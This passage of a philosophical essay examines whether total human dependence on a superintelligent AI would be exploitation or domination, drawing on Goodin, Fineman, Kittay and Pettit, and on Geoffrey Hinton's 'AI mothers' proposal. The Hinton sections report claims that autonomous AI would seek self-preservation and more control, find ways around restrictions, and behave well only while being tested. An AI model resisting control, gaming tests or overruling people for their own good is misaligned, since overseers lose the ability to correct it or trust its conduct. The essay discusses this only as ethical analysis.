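Whether the supplier has discretion depends on what the AI is like. In *Varieties of economic dependence*, Cockburn (2021) identifies dependence on someone with discretionary control of resources as the kind that matters for Goodin's argument. People with a legal right to a benefit still depend on the state, but officials cannot choose whether to pay them, as a rich relative supporting them could. The kind keeper has complete discretion, like the relative. The fixed keeper has less, because it can never decide to harm people, though it may be free to decide what counts as help. The mindless system makes no decisions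 in the relevant sense, so it could fail people terribly but could not exploit them. The removable keeper may have discretion from day to day, but people can replace it, so it does not meet the third condition.

A dependency can be exploitable without anyone exploiting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who performs life-saving surgery for a reasonable fee. The patient has no alternative, but the doctor takes no unfair advantage. A shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard might be taking unfair advantage of its customers. If exploitation means taking unfair advantage, exploiters must gain something, and a superintelligence that needed nothing from humans would have little to gain from them. Humans might have more to fear from neglect. Goodin defines exploitation more broadly, as wrongful behaviour that breaches the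 norm of protecting the vulnerable, and neglect would breach that norm.

The kind keeper neglects nobody and takes no unfair advantage, so it exploits no one on either definition. Goodin would probably still object. He calls complete independence an illusory ideal, but in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* he holds that a dependency must meet certain criteria to be morally acceptable. He thinks a welfare state can meet them, unlike more individual kinds of help. Panitch and Horne explain in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need* that private helpers can turn people away arbitrarily, whereas a state agency has to apply a rule. The kind keeper resembles a private helper on an enormous scale.

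### Who would have the duty?

Goodin's principle applies to *moral agents*, which are beings that can recognise duties, act on them and deserve blame when they fail to. A superintelligence that was a moral agent would hold nearly all of the duty to protect the people who depended on it, because it would be in Anton's final position towards everyone at once. Humans would keep a small share. For example, parents would still have to feed their children, even though the food came from the AI.

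An AI could be extremely capable without being a moral agent. It could meet Pettit's fairly low standard for agency without understanding that it owed anyone anything. Such a machine could not wrong the people it harmed, so any duty to protect them would have to fall on other people.

The people who built the AI are the obvious candidates for this duty. Everyone else's future depended on them while they could still decide whether to go ahead, so Goodin's principle would give them a very strong duty to protect everyone else. Governments and investors that could have stopped them would share this duty, and would also be responsible for checking what the builders were doing.

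Builders might answer that a competitor would have done the same anyway. This excuse is awkward for Goodin because, by his own principle, people were hardly vulnerable to one company's choice if the outcome would have been the same whatever it did. Goodin's discussion of blame suggests part of a reply. He imagines that one person gives a victim a slow but lethal poison, and another shoots the victim dead as the poison begins to work. He argues that each is fully responsible for the death because each did enough to cause it, so their shares of responsibility add up to more than the whole.

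This shows that a company could deserve full blame even if it had rivals, but not that anyone would have been safer if that company had held back. Goodin therefore needs his further claim that people can be vulnerable to us collectively as well as individually. The companies might have been able to prevent total dependence together even if none could have done so alone. If so, each would have had a responsibility to seek an agreement with the others.

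A company might also expect the state to deal with the consequences. Goodin describes a firm that makes a quick profit from a process it knows will cause lasting harm, then goes bankrupt and leaves the government to clean up. If the government does not, he holds it partly responsible, but the firm is still fully responsible. He also argues that a country that dumps nuclear waste at sea, knowing that others will copy it, is responsible for its own waste and partly responsible for theirs. By the same reasoning, a company that started a race to build superintelligence could bear some responsibility for what its rivals built.

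A gradual handover is harder to assess, because no single decision is enough to cause total dependence and perhaps none is necessary. Goodin considers a collision in thick fog between a driver with worn tyres and another with weak eyesight. Both faults contributed to the crash, but bad luck played such a large part that the drivers' shares of responsibility add up to less than full responsibility for it. The many people who took part in a handover might likewise deserve only a little blame each, and their combined blame might seem tiny compared with the loss.

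But Goodin thinks assigning tasks in advance is more fundamental than assigning blame afterwards. In one of his examples, a neglected child dies. The neighbours could see more of the neglect than the public health visitor could, but he holds the visitor more responsible because detecting neglect was the visitor's job. In a handover, many people might notice humans losing control of particular things, while nobody had the job of watching the overall result. The principle gives a society a reason to assign that job while somebody can still do it.

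Once humans had lost control, the builders' duty would shrink, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. They could no longer correct or replace the system, which is normally necessary for seeing to a result. Their remaining duties would be small compared with what they could have done earlier. They would have to share with everyone else anything they still knew about how they had trained the system and which requests it tended to grant, help people store supplies and preserve useful skills, and refuse to give the system any powers it still lacked.

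The builders would still deserve blame. Goodin separates responsibility from liability to pay, using the case of ten yachtsmen who are each fully responsible for the same $100 of damage to a jetty. The owner should collect only $100, but the yachtsmen who don't pay remain fully responsible. After a loss of control, the builders might be unable to compensate anyone, because the system would determine what their money was worth.

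Goodin's principle concerns what agents should do with the choices they have. If the superintelligence is not a moral agent, people's duties under the principle are therefore greatest before total dependence begins. It may seem strange, but after that people could be most vulnerable when hardly anyone is left who owes them protection.

### Do interests do the real work?

Panitch and Horne argue that vulnerability is a "mere middle-man" in arguments about what societies owe their members. To be vulnerable is to be at risk of harm, which is bad only because the harm would be bad. A theory of vulnerability therefore has to specify a harm, such as exploitation or the loss of autonomy, and explain that people are open to it because they lack something they need. The harm is then the reason to act and the need determines what should be provided, so the theory would lose nothing by leaving out the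 word "vulnerable".

Panitch and Horne are right about why protection matters. We should feed a hungry baby because starving is bad for the baby. But the baby's interest in food does not determine who must provide it, since that interest would be just as strong whoever happened to be nearby. Goodin says the duty falls on you in particular because you are specially able to help, and an account of who is vulnerable to whom captures this. Panitch and Horne can accept such an account because their criticism is about duties of justice, and they agree that vulnerability helps to explain why individuals should care for those who depend on them. Total dependence on one superintelligence looks more like that kind of relationship than like a question of how to design a welfare state.

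The objection is more troublesome in the case of the kind keeper, which meets everyone's needs. If being at risk is not itself a harm, a defender of the vulnerability principle must say what harm these people are at risk of. One possible answer is starvation or attack, since the keeper could change. How bad their position is would then depend on how likely and how terrible such a change would be. Another answer, based on the work of the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, whom Panitch and Horne discuss, is the loss of self-determination. People might suffer that harm while the keeper was still kind, because they would have no control over their society's future. This complaint is much stronger, but someone who already valued self-determination could make it without mentioning vulnerability.

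Panitch and Horne also argue that a duty to prevent harm by meeting basic needs requires less than its supporters suppose. They say it cannot justify health care for everyone, including the well-off, or care beyond a bare minimum. A superintelligence could fulfil such a duty by giving people food, shelter and medicine, as a good owner does for a dog. Goodin's principle protects people's interests, which may include much more than their basic needs, so he can ask more of the AI. He would then have to say which interests it must protect, and whether people or the AI should decide what those interests are.

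### A duty that nobody can enforce

Even if a superintelligence had a duty to protect people, nobody could make it do so. Parents who starve their children may lose custody or go to prison, and doctors who neglect their patients may lose their licences. Goodin cannot dismiss this difference, because he says it would make no sense to give people tasks without holding them accountable for their performance.

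A duty can exist even when no one can enforce it. A castaway who finds a baby on a desert island must feed it even if no court will ever hear of the case, and if the castaway is decent, the baby will live. A superintelligence that was a moral agent might likewise protect people because it recognised that it should. The duty would also let people ask for protection as something it owed them, even if it could ignore them.

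But the duty would add little protection. Like a promise from the kind keeper, it would work only as long as the AI was willing to honour it.

The vulnerability principle gives people a reason to act before they become totally dependent. Panitch and Horne report that Goodin's norm requires us not to exploit the vulnerable and to do everything we can to prevent others from exploiting them. While humans still have control, voters can remove governments and courts can stop companies, so those with a duty to prevent total dependence must answer to somebody. The builders of a superintelligent AI could not meet their responsibility by predicting that it would recognise its duties. Responsibility in Goodin's sense includes checking the result and correcting it if necessary, and the builders would be giving up the power to do that.

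## What changes if vulnerability is part of every human life?

Goodin's principle applies to people who are specially vulnerable to somebody's choices. In *The Vulnerable Subject*, by contrast, the American legal scholar Martha Fineman (2008) calls vulnerability "universal and constant", and says people are vulnerable because they are human, not because they are old, sick or poor. If she is right, everyone already depends on things more powerful than themselves, so anyone who objects to total dependence on a superintelligence has to say how it differs from the dependence in ordinary life.

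### The vulnerable subject

In her 2024 essay *Understanding the Duty to Care*, Fineman argues that liberal law imagines a person who starts out free and independent and mainly needs the state to leave them alone. She would replace this figure with the *vulnerable subject*, a person whose body can be hurt and who relies on other people and on institutions throughout life.

Families, schools, workplaces, hospitals and banks cannot remove anyone's vulnerability, but they can provide resources for coping with it, which Fineman calls *resilience*. A worker with savings and health insurance can still break a leg, but is more likely than one without them to recover without losing their home. Fineman points out that history, politics and law shaped these institutions, so they are not natural. The state is therefore unavoidably involved in people's lives, and she concludes that it has a responsibility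 to make institutions respond to human vulnerability. She prefers to speak of this responsibility rather than of an individual's right to care.

Universal vulnerability also changes what it means to treat people equally. In *The Vulnerable Subject and the Responsive State*, Fineman (2010) criticises American equal protection law for requiring the same treatment for everyone while ignoring existing inequalities. A kind superintelligence could easily meet that requirement by applying one set of rules to all humans. In her 2008 article, Fineman asks instead whom institutions favour and how they manage the vulnerability that everyone shares. Under total dependence, one system would control all the resources that make people resilient, and it could take away any reserve they built up.

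Fineman would not object just because the AI was much stronger than the people it served. She accepts that some relationships, such as those between parent and child or doctor and patient, have to be unequal, and asks whether they divide power, benefits and burdens justly. But she says a democratic state is best placed to make the rules for such relationships, and she rejects markets, religions and companies as alternatives. She would presumably also reject a superintelligence that made the rules by itself. She does not defend this preference for democracy in her essay, and someone who trusted a kind superintelligence more than any parliament would want an argument for it.

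The philosopher Judith Butler distinguishes the vulnerability everyone shares from its unequal distribution. In *Frames of War* (2009), Butler uses *precariousness* to mean that everyone can be injured or killed and needs other people to survive. *Precarity* is a political condition in which some groups lack the support that others have, and so face more injury, violence and death. *What's Critical about Vulnerability?* (2016) credits Butler with rethinking vulnerability in terms of our dependence on each other, but argues that many theorists still need a standard for telling objectionable vulnerability from acceptable vulnerability. Butler's distinction would help us criticise a superintelligence that fed one continent and neglected another. It helps less with the kind keeper, which leaves no group more exposed than the rest.

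In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre asks what sort of character dependent creatures need. He argues that people learn to think for themselves only because others feed, protect and teach them, and that they later owe care in return, often to different people. The traits that sustain this giving and receiving, which he calls the *virtues of acknowledged dependence*, include generosity towards people who may never return it and the ability to accept help gratefully without feeling burdened by what they owe. People living under a kind superintelligence would have plenty of practice at accepting help. But if it nursed the sick and taught children better than they could, they would have fewer chances to help others, and MacIntyre would have reason to count that as a loss even if everybody was well looked after.

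### Three kinds of vulnerability

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, agree that vulnerability is universal but think we also need to know where it comes from. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances. For example, a flood might put an insured family in a rich country into emergency housing for a few weeks, but permanently ruin a family in a poor country. *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive or oppressive relationships, or from a response to vulnerability that makes it worse.

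Rogers and colleagues take their main example of a response that made things worse from Australia. In 2007 an official inquiry examined the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities. Its recommendations included involving local people in the solution. The federal government instead declared an emergency, suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act, sent in more police and limited which shops families could spend their welfare payments in. Some communities welcomed some of these measures. But Rogers and colleagues argue that the policy left Aboriginal people more exposed than other Australians to legal penalties and to interference in their homes, often with little evidence that this protected children.

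Rogers and colleagues wrote about medicine and social policy, not AI, but we can use their scheme to sort the harms people would be exposed to under total dependence.

| Kind of vulnerability | What people would be open to | How the AI would affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Hunger, illness, grief and death | It could make many of these harms rarer, but people would still have bodies and needs |
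| Situational | Losing food, energy, medicine and money all at once | It would be the only supplier, and people could not leave |
| Pathogenic | Abuse, being overruled for their own good, and forgetting how to manage without help | Its power or its help would create the danger |

The situational harms might never happen. Rogers and colleagues say that all humans are *dispositionally* vulnerable to hunger, because they would starve without food, but that most people in rich countries are not *occurrently* vulnerable to it, because they are in no present danger of starving. Under the kind keeper, people's occurrent vulnerability might be lower than ever, but their dispositional vulnerability to one supplier would be extreme and permanent.

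Total dependence could become pathogenic without anyone intending harm. Suppose people let an AI run their farms because it grew more food, and after two generations nobody else knew how to farm. The AI would have met an inherent need while making people less able to meet it themselves. The mindless system could do this as easily as the kind keeper, because help can weaken people's abilities whether or not the helper has a will.

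Rogers and colleagues also list domination among the sources of pathogenic vulnerability. Their account could therefore include the republican complaint about the kind keeper, but they offer no theory of domination, so they would need someone else's to show that the keeper dominates people.

The three kinds of vulnerability call for different responses. Goodin holds that our duties to vulnerable people do not depend on how they became vulnerable. Rogers and colleagues disagree, because how people became vulnerable often determines what help is appropriate. If an AI had made people helpless by doing everything for them, doing even more would not put this right, even if it met all their needs. Rogers and colleagues think that help should restore people's ability to act for themselves wherever possible, and that it is most likely to do so when those people take part in it.

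### Human-like chatbots and the European ban

No AI system yet controls everything people need, but some people already depend heavily on chatbots for company. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the three kinds of vulnerability to chatbots that remember personal details, speak warmly and present what they do as care. It argues that the harm often lies in a long series of replies rather than in any single one. A lonely man might get a kind and sensible answer every evening and gradually stop calling his friends. This would be pathogenic vulnerability, because a product meant to relieve his loneliness would have displaced the friends who could have relieved it.

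According to Xu and colleagues, users seldom notice this happening because it feels as if things are going well. Someone who has slowly handed their decisions to a chatbot may be satisfied, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the decisions are still their own. The same would be true of a society pleased with a gradual handover.

Xu and colleagues reject two common remedies. Making every chatbot cold would take away comfort that has helped isolated people, including some suicidal students. Special rules for listed groups would miss anyone outside those groups and could conflict for people who belong to more than one. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask whether the rules for old, ill or isolated people should apply.

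Xu and colleagues would regulate *vulnerability situations* instead. A situation combines the user's condition, the topic, how the relationship is developing, and features of the product such as its constant availability. For example, if a user became distressed whenever the chatbot was unavailable, the chatbot should gently steer them towards other people. Belonging to a group would still be a reason for extra care, especially with children, because harm to a child's idea of relationships might never show in a conversation. The proposal is a set of norms, not a tested method, and Xu and colleagues admit that it requires more than current systems can reliably do.

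Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act lists the vulnerabilities it covers. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban might therefore not protect a healthy, well-paid man of forty whose wife has just died, whereas Xu and colleagues would count his grief as a vulnerability. The Act might still protect him, because a "social or economic situation" could cover a good deal, and another ban in the same article covers manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the target is.

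The European ban would be a poor fit for total dependence. Everyone would be vulnerable for the same reason, which does not seem to be a *specific* situation, and the kind keeper need not distort anyone's behaviour or cause significant harm. The approach of Xu and colleagues fits better because it does not require one group to be worse off than another. However, it also requires that users can dispute the AI's judgement of their situation and that the system takes their objections into account. Nobody could enforce this requirement under total dependence.

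### If everyone is vulnerable, what is the complaint?

If everyone is vulnerable, vulnerability may seem useless for identifying a wrong. Rogers and colleagues report that in medical research ethics, so many groups came to count as vulnerable that the label no longer showed who needed what. In *Vulnerability Theory and the Role of Government*, Kohn says that Fineman's theory does not indicate how to divide resources among vulnerable people, although she thinks vulnerability may still be useful in designing social policy. Similarly, a superintelligence could not decide which patients to treat first based only on the fact that all of them were vulnerable.

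Going back to a list of vulnerable groups also creates a problem, because the label can stigmatise the people on it. To avoid both problems, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, use the philosopher Florencia Luna's idea that vulnerability is made up of *layers*, which circumstances can add or take away. Road-safety policy has usually treated pedestrians and cyclists as the vulnerable ones, because they have no vehicle around them. But the driver of a partly automated car may have to supervise a system they do not understand, with little training, and take the blame if it fails. The same kind of technology can protect or endanger a driver. Mukherjee and colleagues mention a man whose car drove him to hospital during a heart attack, and another who relied too much on a similar feature and died when his car hit a barrier.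 Neither man belonged to a group on the usual list.

The idea that vulnerability comes in layers is a good answer to the objection that everyone is vulnerable anyway. Everyone needs air, but a diver who breathes through a hose is also vulnerable to whoever works the pump. Telling the diver that we all need air would be no comfort. Total dependence on a superintelligent AI would give everyone an added layer of vulnerability like the diver's. That layer would be universal but not inherent, since people could have avoided it, and sharing it with everyone else would not make it acceptable.

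But the answer depends on there being a person who controls the pump. Our universal need for air explains why that control matters so much, but not what is wrong with somebody having it. A defender of Fineman would have to draw that explanation from her claims about just institutions and democracy.

### Who decides what protection people need?

Officials who call people vulnerable often go on to make decisions for them. The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from 1979, called for special protection of groups such as the very sick and people in institutions. Rogers and colleagues observe that this protection can damage these groups' health care, because researchers who exclude them learn too little about which treatments work for them.

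*Re-moralising 'vulnerability'* describes something similar in British social policy. In 1996, disabled people won the right to receive money and arrange some of their own services. The government later changed its plans for the scheme, arguing that "vulnerable" disabled people could not make these choices. Housing officials had wide discretion over who counted as vulnerable, and women often did better than men because they were more willing to defer and accept dependence. People who depended on a superintelligence might likewise learn to act helpless if it gave more to those who seemed most in need.

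To guard against this danger, Rogers and colleagues add to Goodin's duty of protection a duty to promote *autonomy*, the capacity to run one's own life. They favour a *relational* view of autonomy, on which people develop and keep this capacity only with a great deal of support from others. Helping people therefore need not conflict with respecting them. A superintelligence that accepted this view would teach people medicine as well as cure them, and would let them make some bad decisions.

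This is a convincing reply to the charge that a theory of vulnerability has to be paternalistic. The reply is weaker when people are totally dependent on a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would still decide how much autonomy to promote.

Rogers and colleagues also hope that admitting our common vulnerability will change the attitude with which people give help. They take from John O'Neill the idea that dependence is humiliating when it seems to set someone apart from self-sufficient people, and less so when everybody admits to being dependent. A nurse who has been a patient, and expects to be one again, can help out of solidarity rather than as a superior. This hope does not extend to a superintelligence, because it would not need the people it looked after, and all of humanity would be a vulnerable group in relation to it.

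### Can a carer that does not need us fit the theory?

The people who run human institutions get ill and grow old like everyone else. A health minister may become a patient in one of the hospitals she funds. Giving care also makes people vulnerable. Rogers and colleagues criticise an Australian disability report that called unpaid family carers "natural supports" and recommended no direct payment for them, despite recording their depression, poor health and money troubles. Rogers and colleagues follow the philosopher Eva Kittay in saying that carers need someone to look after them too. A superintelligence would never have been a child, and it could look after billions of people without getting tired or poor.

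The AI would still be vulnerable. According to the legal scholarship site New Legal Realism, institutions are "also, although differently, vulnerable", because they can decay and people can corrupt or capture them. An AI might similarly suffer from failing hardware, a fault in its goals or an attack by another AI. But under total dependence the relationship would not be reciprocal, because the AI would not be vulnerable to the people who depend on it. They would share its misfortunes, since they would go hungry if it broke down. Of the four keepers, only the removable one is vulnerable to the people it serves.

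Sharing a weakness with others does not guarantee that people will treat them well. People who knew they would grow old have run terrible homes for the elderly. Good care does not require shared weakness or reciprocity either. An obstetrician need not have given birth, and some parents devote themselves to a severely disabled child who will never look after anybody. MacIntyre expressly includes such children among those to whom we owe care. A superintelligence might understand human weakness perfectly without sharing it, and might look after people very well.

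Reciprocity does give carers a reason to do their job even if they are not kind. Fineman can ask the state to be responsive partly because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, states have so far needed their citizens' work and taxes. She could apply her standard for a good institution to a superintelligence without much change, and the kind keeper might meet most of it. But she could no longer point to anything besides the AI's own character that would keep it meeting the standard.

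Builders might try to restore reciprocity by making an AI that needs something from people, such as their approval before it can act. People would be no better off if the AI could get around this need. If it could not, they could withhold their approval, so they would not be totally dependent on it.

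## Can a party with total power care for the weaker one without dominating it?

Suppose a woman looks after her elderly, bedridden father. She feeds him, washes him and gives him his medicine, and she would never hurt him, although she easily could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some feminist philosophers object that republicans make people like her look suspect. A carer who cleans a wound could infect it instead, and one who helps a patient up could throw them down the stairs. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, carers dominate everyone they look after, and a devoted daughter counts as dominating her father just as a slave owner counts as dominating a slave.

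The objection matters here because the kind keeper also looks after people it could hurt, so if republicans are wrong about the daughter, they may be wrong about the keeper too.

### Is unequal power domination before anyone abuses it?

Like Fineman and MacIntyre, the philosopher Eva Kittay (1995) holds that dependence is part of every life. She adds that dependent people need a lasting relationship with a carer, and that who gives the care often matters as much as the care itself. *依靠與平等* (吳, 2005) traces the moral basis of Kittay's 1999 book *Love's Labor* to Goodin's account of vulnerability. Kittay therefore needs to explain how a relationship can be good when one side has nearly all the power.

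She answers that unequal power is not domination until someone abuses it. The encyclopedia describes abuse in this sense as violating moral standards or acting against the dependent person's best interests. The daughter does neither, so she does not dominate her father. She would dominate him if she stole his pension or left him hungry to punish him for complaining.

Friedman's proposal counts only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination, so on her test, too, the daughter does not dominate her father. The two tests can give different results for other carers. Suppose the father thinks clearly and wants a whisky every evening, but his daughter pours it away to protect his liver. She has interfered in his choice on her own authority, so on Friedman's test she seems to dominate him. On Kittay's test, the answer depends on whether overruling a competent adult for his own good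 violates a moral standard. If the daughter instead stops coming, this is hard to call interference but is plainly against his interests, so Kittay's test deals with neglect more easily.

On either test, a superintelligence with total power would not dominate people if it looked after them properly and did not overrule them. Republicans who disagree need to explain why the keeper dominates and the daughter does not.

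### What the law does for carers

Victoria Costa uses the case of the flattering spouse to object that, under Friedman's test, a violent husband does not dominate his wife if she always manages to placate or avoid him. The political theorist Cécile Laborde suggests that feminists may find republicanism useful because it treats being vulnerable to someone as domination, whether or not that person acts.

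Friedman's supporters could amend the test to count past abuse. Thomas Wartenberg points out that using power once can shape a relationship long afterwards. An employee who has watched her boss fire other people may do whatever he says, even though he has never threatened her. Under the amended test, the husband dominates his wife if he has hit her before, and perhaps if he hit an earlier wife. A superintelligence that had once starved a rebellious city would dominate everyone who knew about it, however gently it behaved later. The kind keeper, however, has no such history. Costa has shown that Friedman's test is too narrow, but not that power is domination when nobody has ever abused it or is likely to.

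Pettit accepts the conclusion his critics find absurd, at least for some parents. In a 1999 discussion he says that in a state of nature, without law or government, caring and uncaring parents alike dominate their children. He need not think the caring parents have done anything wrong. Their children are lucky, but only their parents' characters protect them.

The best republican reply is that most carers live in a society that can punish them for abuse. Christian List and Laura Valentini distinguish what people are physically able to do from what they can do without risking punishment by the rest of their society. The daughter is physically able to injure her father, but a doctor might notice the bruises and call the police. Costa adds that laws against domestic abuse reduce domination even though they only threaten abusers with punishment and don't make abuse impossible. Such penalties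 help to make carers who would do harm what Lovett calls *ignorable*, so that the people they look after can plan their lives without allowing for an attack.

Republicans therefore don't have to condemn care. They want checks on carers, and these need not spoil the relationship. The daughter can love her father just as much if a nurse visits every week. But penalties for abuse only work if somebody is likely to notice it. A man with dementia who sees nobody except his carer may be at her mercy even in a country with excellent laws. Republicans would have to say that she dominates him, however kind she is. That is uncomfortable to say about a kind person, but it is a good reason to send an inspector, and families with a relative in a nursing home usually want inspectors too.

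Republicans used this reply to clear the gentle giants of domination, and it works no better for the kind keeper. The keeper is like Pettit's caring parent in a state of nature, and the people who depend on it could not set up a state to check its power.

Dorothea Gädeke offers a different way to clear carers of domination, by looking at social standing instead of strength. In her example, a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he could do what he liked to the old man, but it would be strange to say that he was the one who dominated, because law and custom allowed others to own him and protected his victim. Similarly, a badly paid live-in nurse may be much stronger than her rich patient and still be the one nobody listens to.

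This view is more favourable to a kind superintelligence than Pettit's is. If everyone, including the AI, treated humans as equals with a right to be heard, the AI's enormous strength might not amount to domination. But the slaveholder can turn to the law once he escapes the robber, whereas people who depended totally on an AI would have nobody to turn to. They would keep their standing only as long as the AI respected it.

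### Hinton's AI mothers

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, thinks that a superintelligence that cares for us is the best we can hope for. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports the argument Hinton made at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any clever AI system that acts on its own to develop two further goals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks attempts to keep such systems submissive will fail, because the systems will be much smarter than us and will find ways around any restrictions. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it will still care about people, rather than replace them, once it is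 more powerful than they are.

Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Hinton on why he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants: "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother". This is close to the difference between the removable keeper and the kind keeper. A republican would choose the assistant, but Hinton chooses the mother because he doubts that people will be able to fire a superintelligence, and if they can't, they would have to hope that it loves them.

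Hinton has kept returning to the idea in 2026. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* describes a talk in Toronto where he said that AI systems should care more about us than about themselves, and that only caring AIs could protect us from rogue ones. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but in Toronto he argued that more powerful AI was inevitable because AI was already so useful. He seems to be offering the proposal as a fallback if people fail to prevent total dependence, rather than as a reason to want it.

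A baby can influence its mother by crying, often a great deal, but it does not control her in the republican sense, because it has no check on her. Its crying affects what she does because she cares, and a mother who stopped caring could ignore it. The baby also cannot decide what she does when she comes. If it wants the bottle of bleach under the sink, a good mother will take the bottle away and let it cry. People with an AI mother could likewise expect it to listen when they complained but to decide for itself what was good for them.

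At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton said that even an AI that could rewrite its own code should not want to remove its concern for us. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he compared such an AI to a mother who would like to sleep when her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is sensible, since people who care about someone usually want to go on caring. Real concern might therefore help to preserve itself in a way that an imposed rule would not.

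Hinton's proposal still leaves us with a keeper that is kind by choice, because the AI he describes could remove its maternal instinct but doesn't want to. He told the Las Vegas audience that *most* such AIs would not want to, which allows for exceptions. Pettit would say that an inner force reduces domination only if it disables the agent, and a mother who could suppress her instinct but chooses to keep it is not disabled. Even an AI that couldn't remove the instinct might overrule people in the name of looking after them, as mothers often do, rightly in the case of babies.

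### What Hinton's critics say

Hinton told his Las Vegas audience that he did not know how to build a maternal instinct into a machine, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that researchers still have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first.

Boran reports a deeper objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine could at best simulate caring, and the simulation might not last if its incentives changed. The worry about incentives seems more important, because people who depended on an AI would need it to behave well reliably, and a machine without feelings might do that. Real feelings don't guarantee good behaviour either, since parents who love their children sometimes neglect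 them. But we trust mothers mostly because of long experience with human beings, and that experience doesn't cover machines.

Some critics doubt that there is a maternal instinct for an AI to copy. Harrison Dupré, in *Mommy Issues*, asks whether the instinct exists, and Boran says that the idea of one fits poorly with how varied pregnancy, birth and caring for a child are. Hinton could reply that his proposal only requires that most mothers look after their babies. But if they do so partly because relatives help them and other people would be appalled if they didn't, an AI given only the feelings would lack much of what makes mothers reliable. Hinton himself mentioned social pressure on mothers when he presented the proposal.

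Boran's main complaint is that the proposal is sexist, because it treats caring as women's work and self-sacrifice as natural to women. Calling the AI a parent would answer part of this complaint. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also thinks that carers can teach us something about making AI share our goals, and her *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* includes grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers among them. But changing the word would not answer Boran's further complaint, that we need governance and accountability rather than a hope that the machine will be selfless. Republicans would agree with her. Hinton would presumably reply that we will lose accountability once AI is much cleverer than we are.

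The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told Egan that Hinton had framed the problem in the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and says that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to give it up. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that she still described AI as a tool when she and Hinton appeared together in August 2026. Hinton argues that a superintelligence would not remain a tool, and Li does not show that it would. But she is right that an adult loses something by being treated as a baby, even if fed and safe. A mother listens to a baby's cries for signs of hunger or pain, but she doesn't ask for its opinion. Pettit makes a similar point when he says that free people have a voice worth hearing.

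Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, suggested at the same Las Vegas conference that people should build collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. But people who depended totally on an AI could not refuse to keep working with it, as collaborators usually can, so they would rely on its goodwill, as they would with an AI mother.

### How far is a superintelligence like a mother?

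Motherhood shows that someone with nearly total power over another can use it well, which supports Kittay. But ordinary motherhood has at least four features that a superintelligence might lack, and they matter differently to the two accounts.

A mother decides what her baby eats, when it sleeps and whom it meets, and nobody objects, because the baby cannot decide these things itself. If she still decided them when her son was forty, we would think something had gone badly wrong, even if she chose well. Her power is supposed to shrink as he becomes able to run his own life, and eventually he can leave. People who depended totally on an AI would grow up but could never leave its care. This mainly troubles republicans, who object to adults living under someone's unchecked power for any length of time, let alone for ever. It is less of a problem for Kittay, because some people need care all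 their lives and can receive it without being wronged. The bedridden father will depend on his daughter until he dies, and she is not at fault for that.

Mothers also answer to other people. A baby can't hold its mother to account, but a court can take it away from her, and a grandmother or neighbour may criticise her long before that. Hinton's proposal would give an AI a mother's feelings without these outside checks. He might reply that other caring AIs could provide them, since he expects such AIs to protect us from rogue ones. They might well stop a single AI that turned cruel, but they would be less help if they all agreed on something people didn't want, such as a ban on dangerous sports. Lovett uses the term *latent team* for agents who have already overcome the obstacles to acting together, or are about to. His idea explains why a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant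 has reason to feel exposed, because the diners and staff can count on one another to help throw him out. AIs with the same maternal instinct could probably count on one another in the same way, so republicans would worry about their power as a group.

The absence of outsiders is also a problem for the care account. Kittay's distinction between power and abuse is only useful in practice if someone can tell when abuse has begun. Babies can't, which is one reason other adults keep an eye on them. Hinton gives reasons to think people could be equally helpless. He has said that AI might control us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. In Tenerife he also warned that an AI might behave well just to pass a test if it noticed someone was testing it. He called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. If an AI did this, people might go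 on believing that it cared for them like a mother long after it had started to mistreat them.

A third difference is that every mother was once a child. She may not remember being a baby, but she remembers being small, frightened and unable to make adults understand. A superintelligence would have no such memories. This is a problem for the care account but not for the republican one. Kittay thinks it matters who gives the care, whereas republicans think a master who was once a slave is still a master, as were the freed slaves in ancient Rome who owned slaves themselves.

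The difference may matter less than it seems, because adults, unlike babies, can say what hurts. Hinton also sometimes treats AI as the child. HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* quotes him asking whether you would teach your own child to read with the diaries of serial killers, which he offers as a guide to choosing what AI systems learn from. On this view, an AI would have had a kind of upbringing under human control. We don't know whether that would make it sympathetic to dependent creatures, since only some people who were powerless as children grow up gentle.

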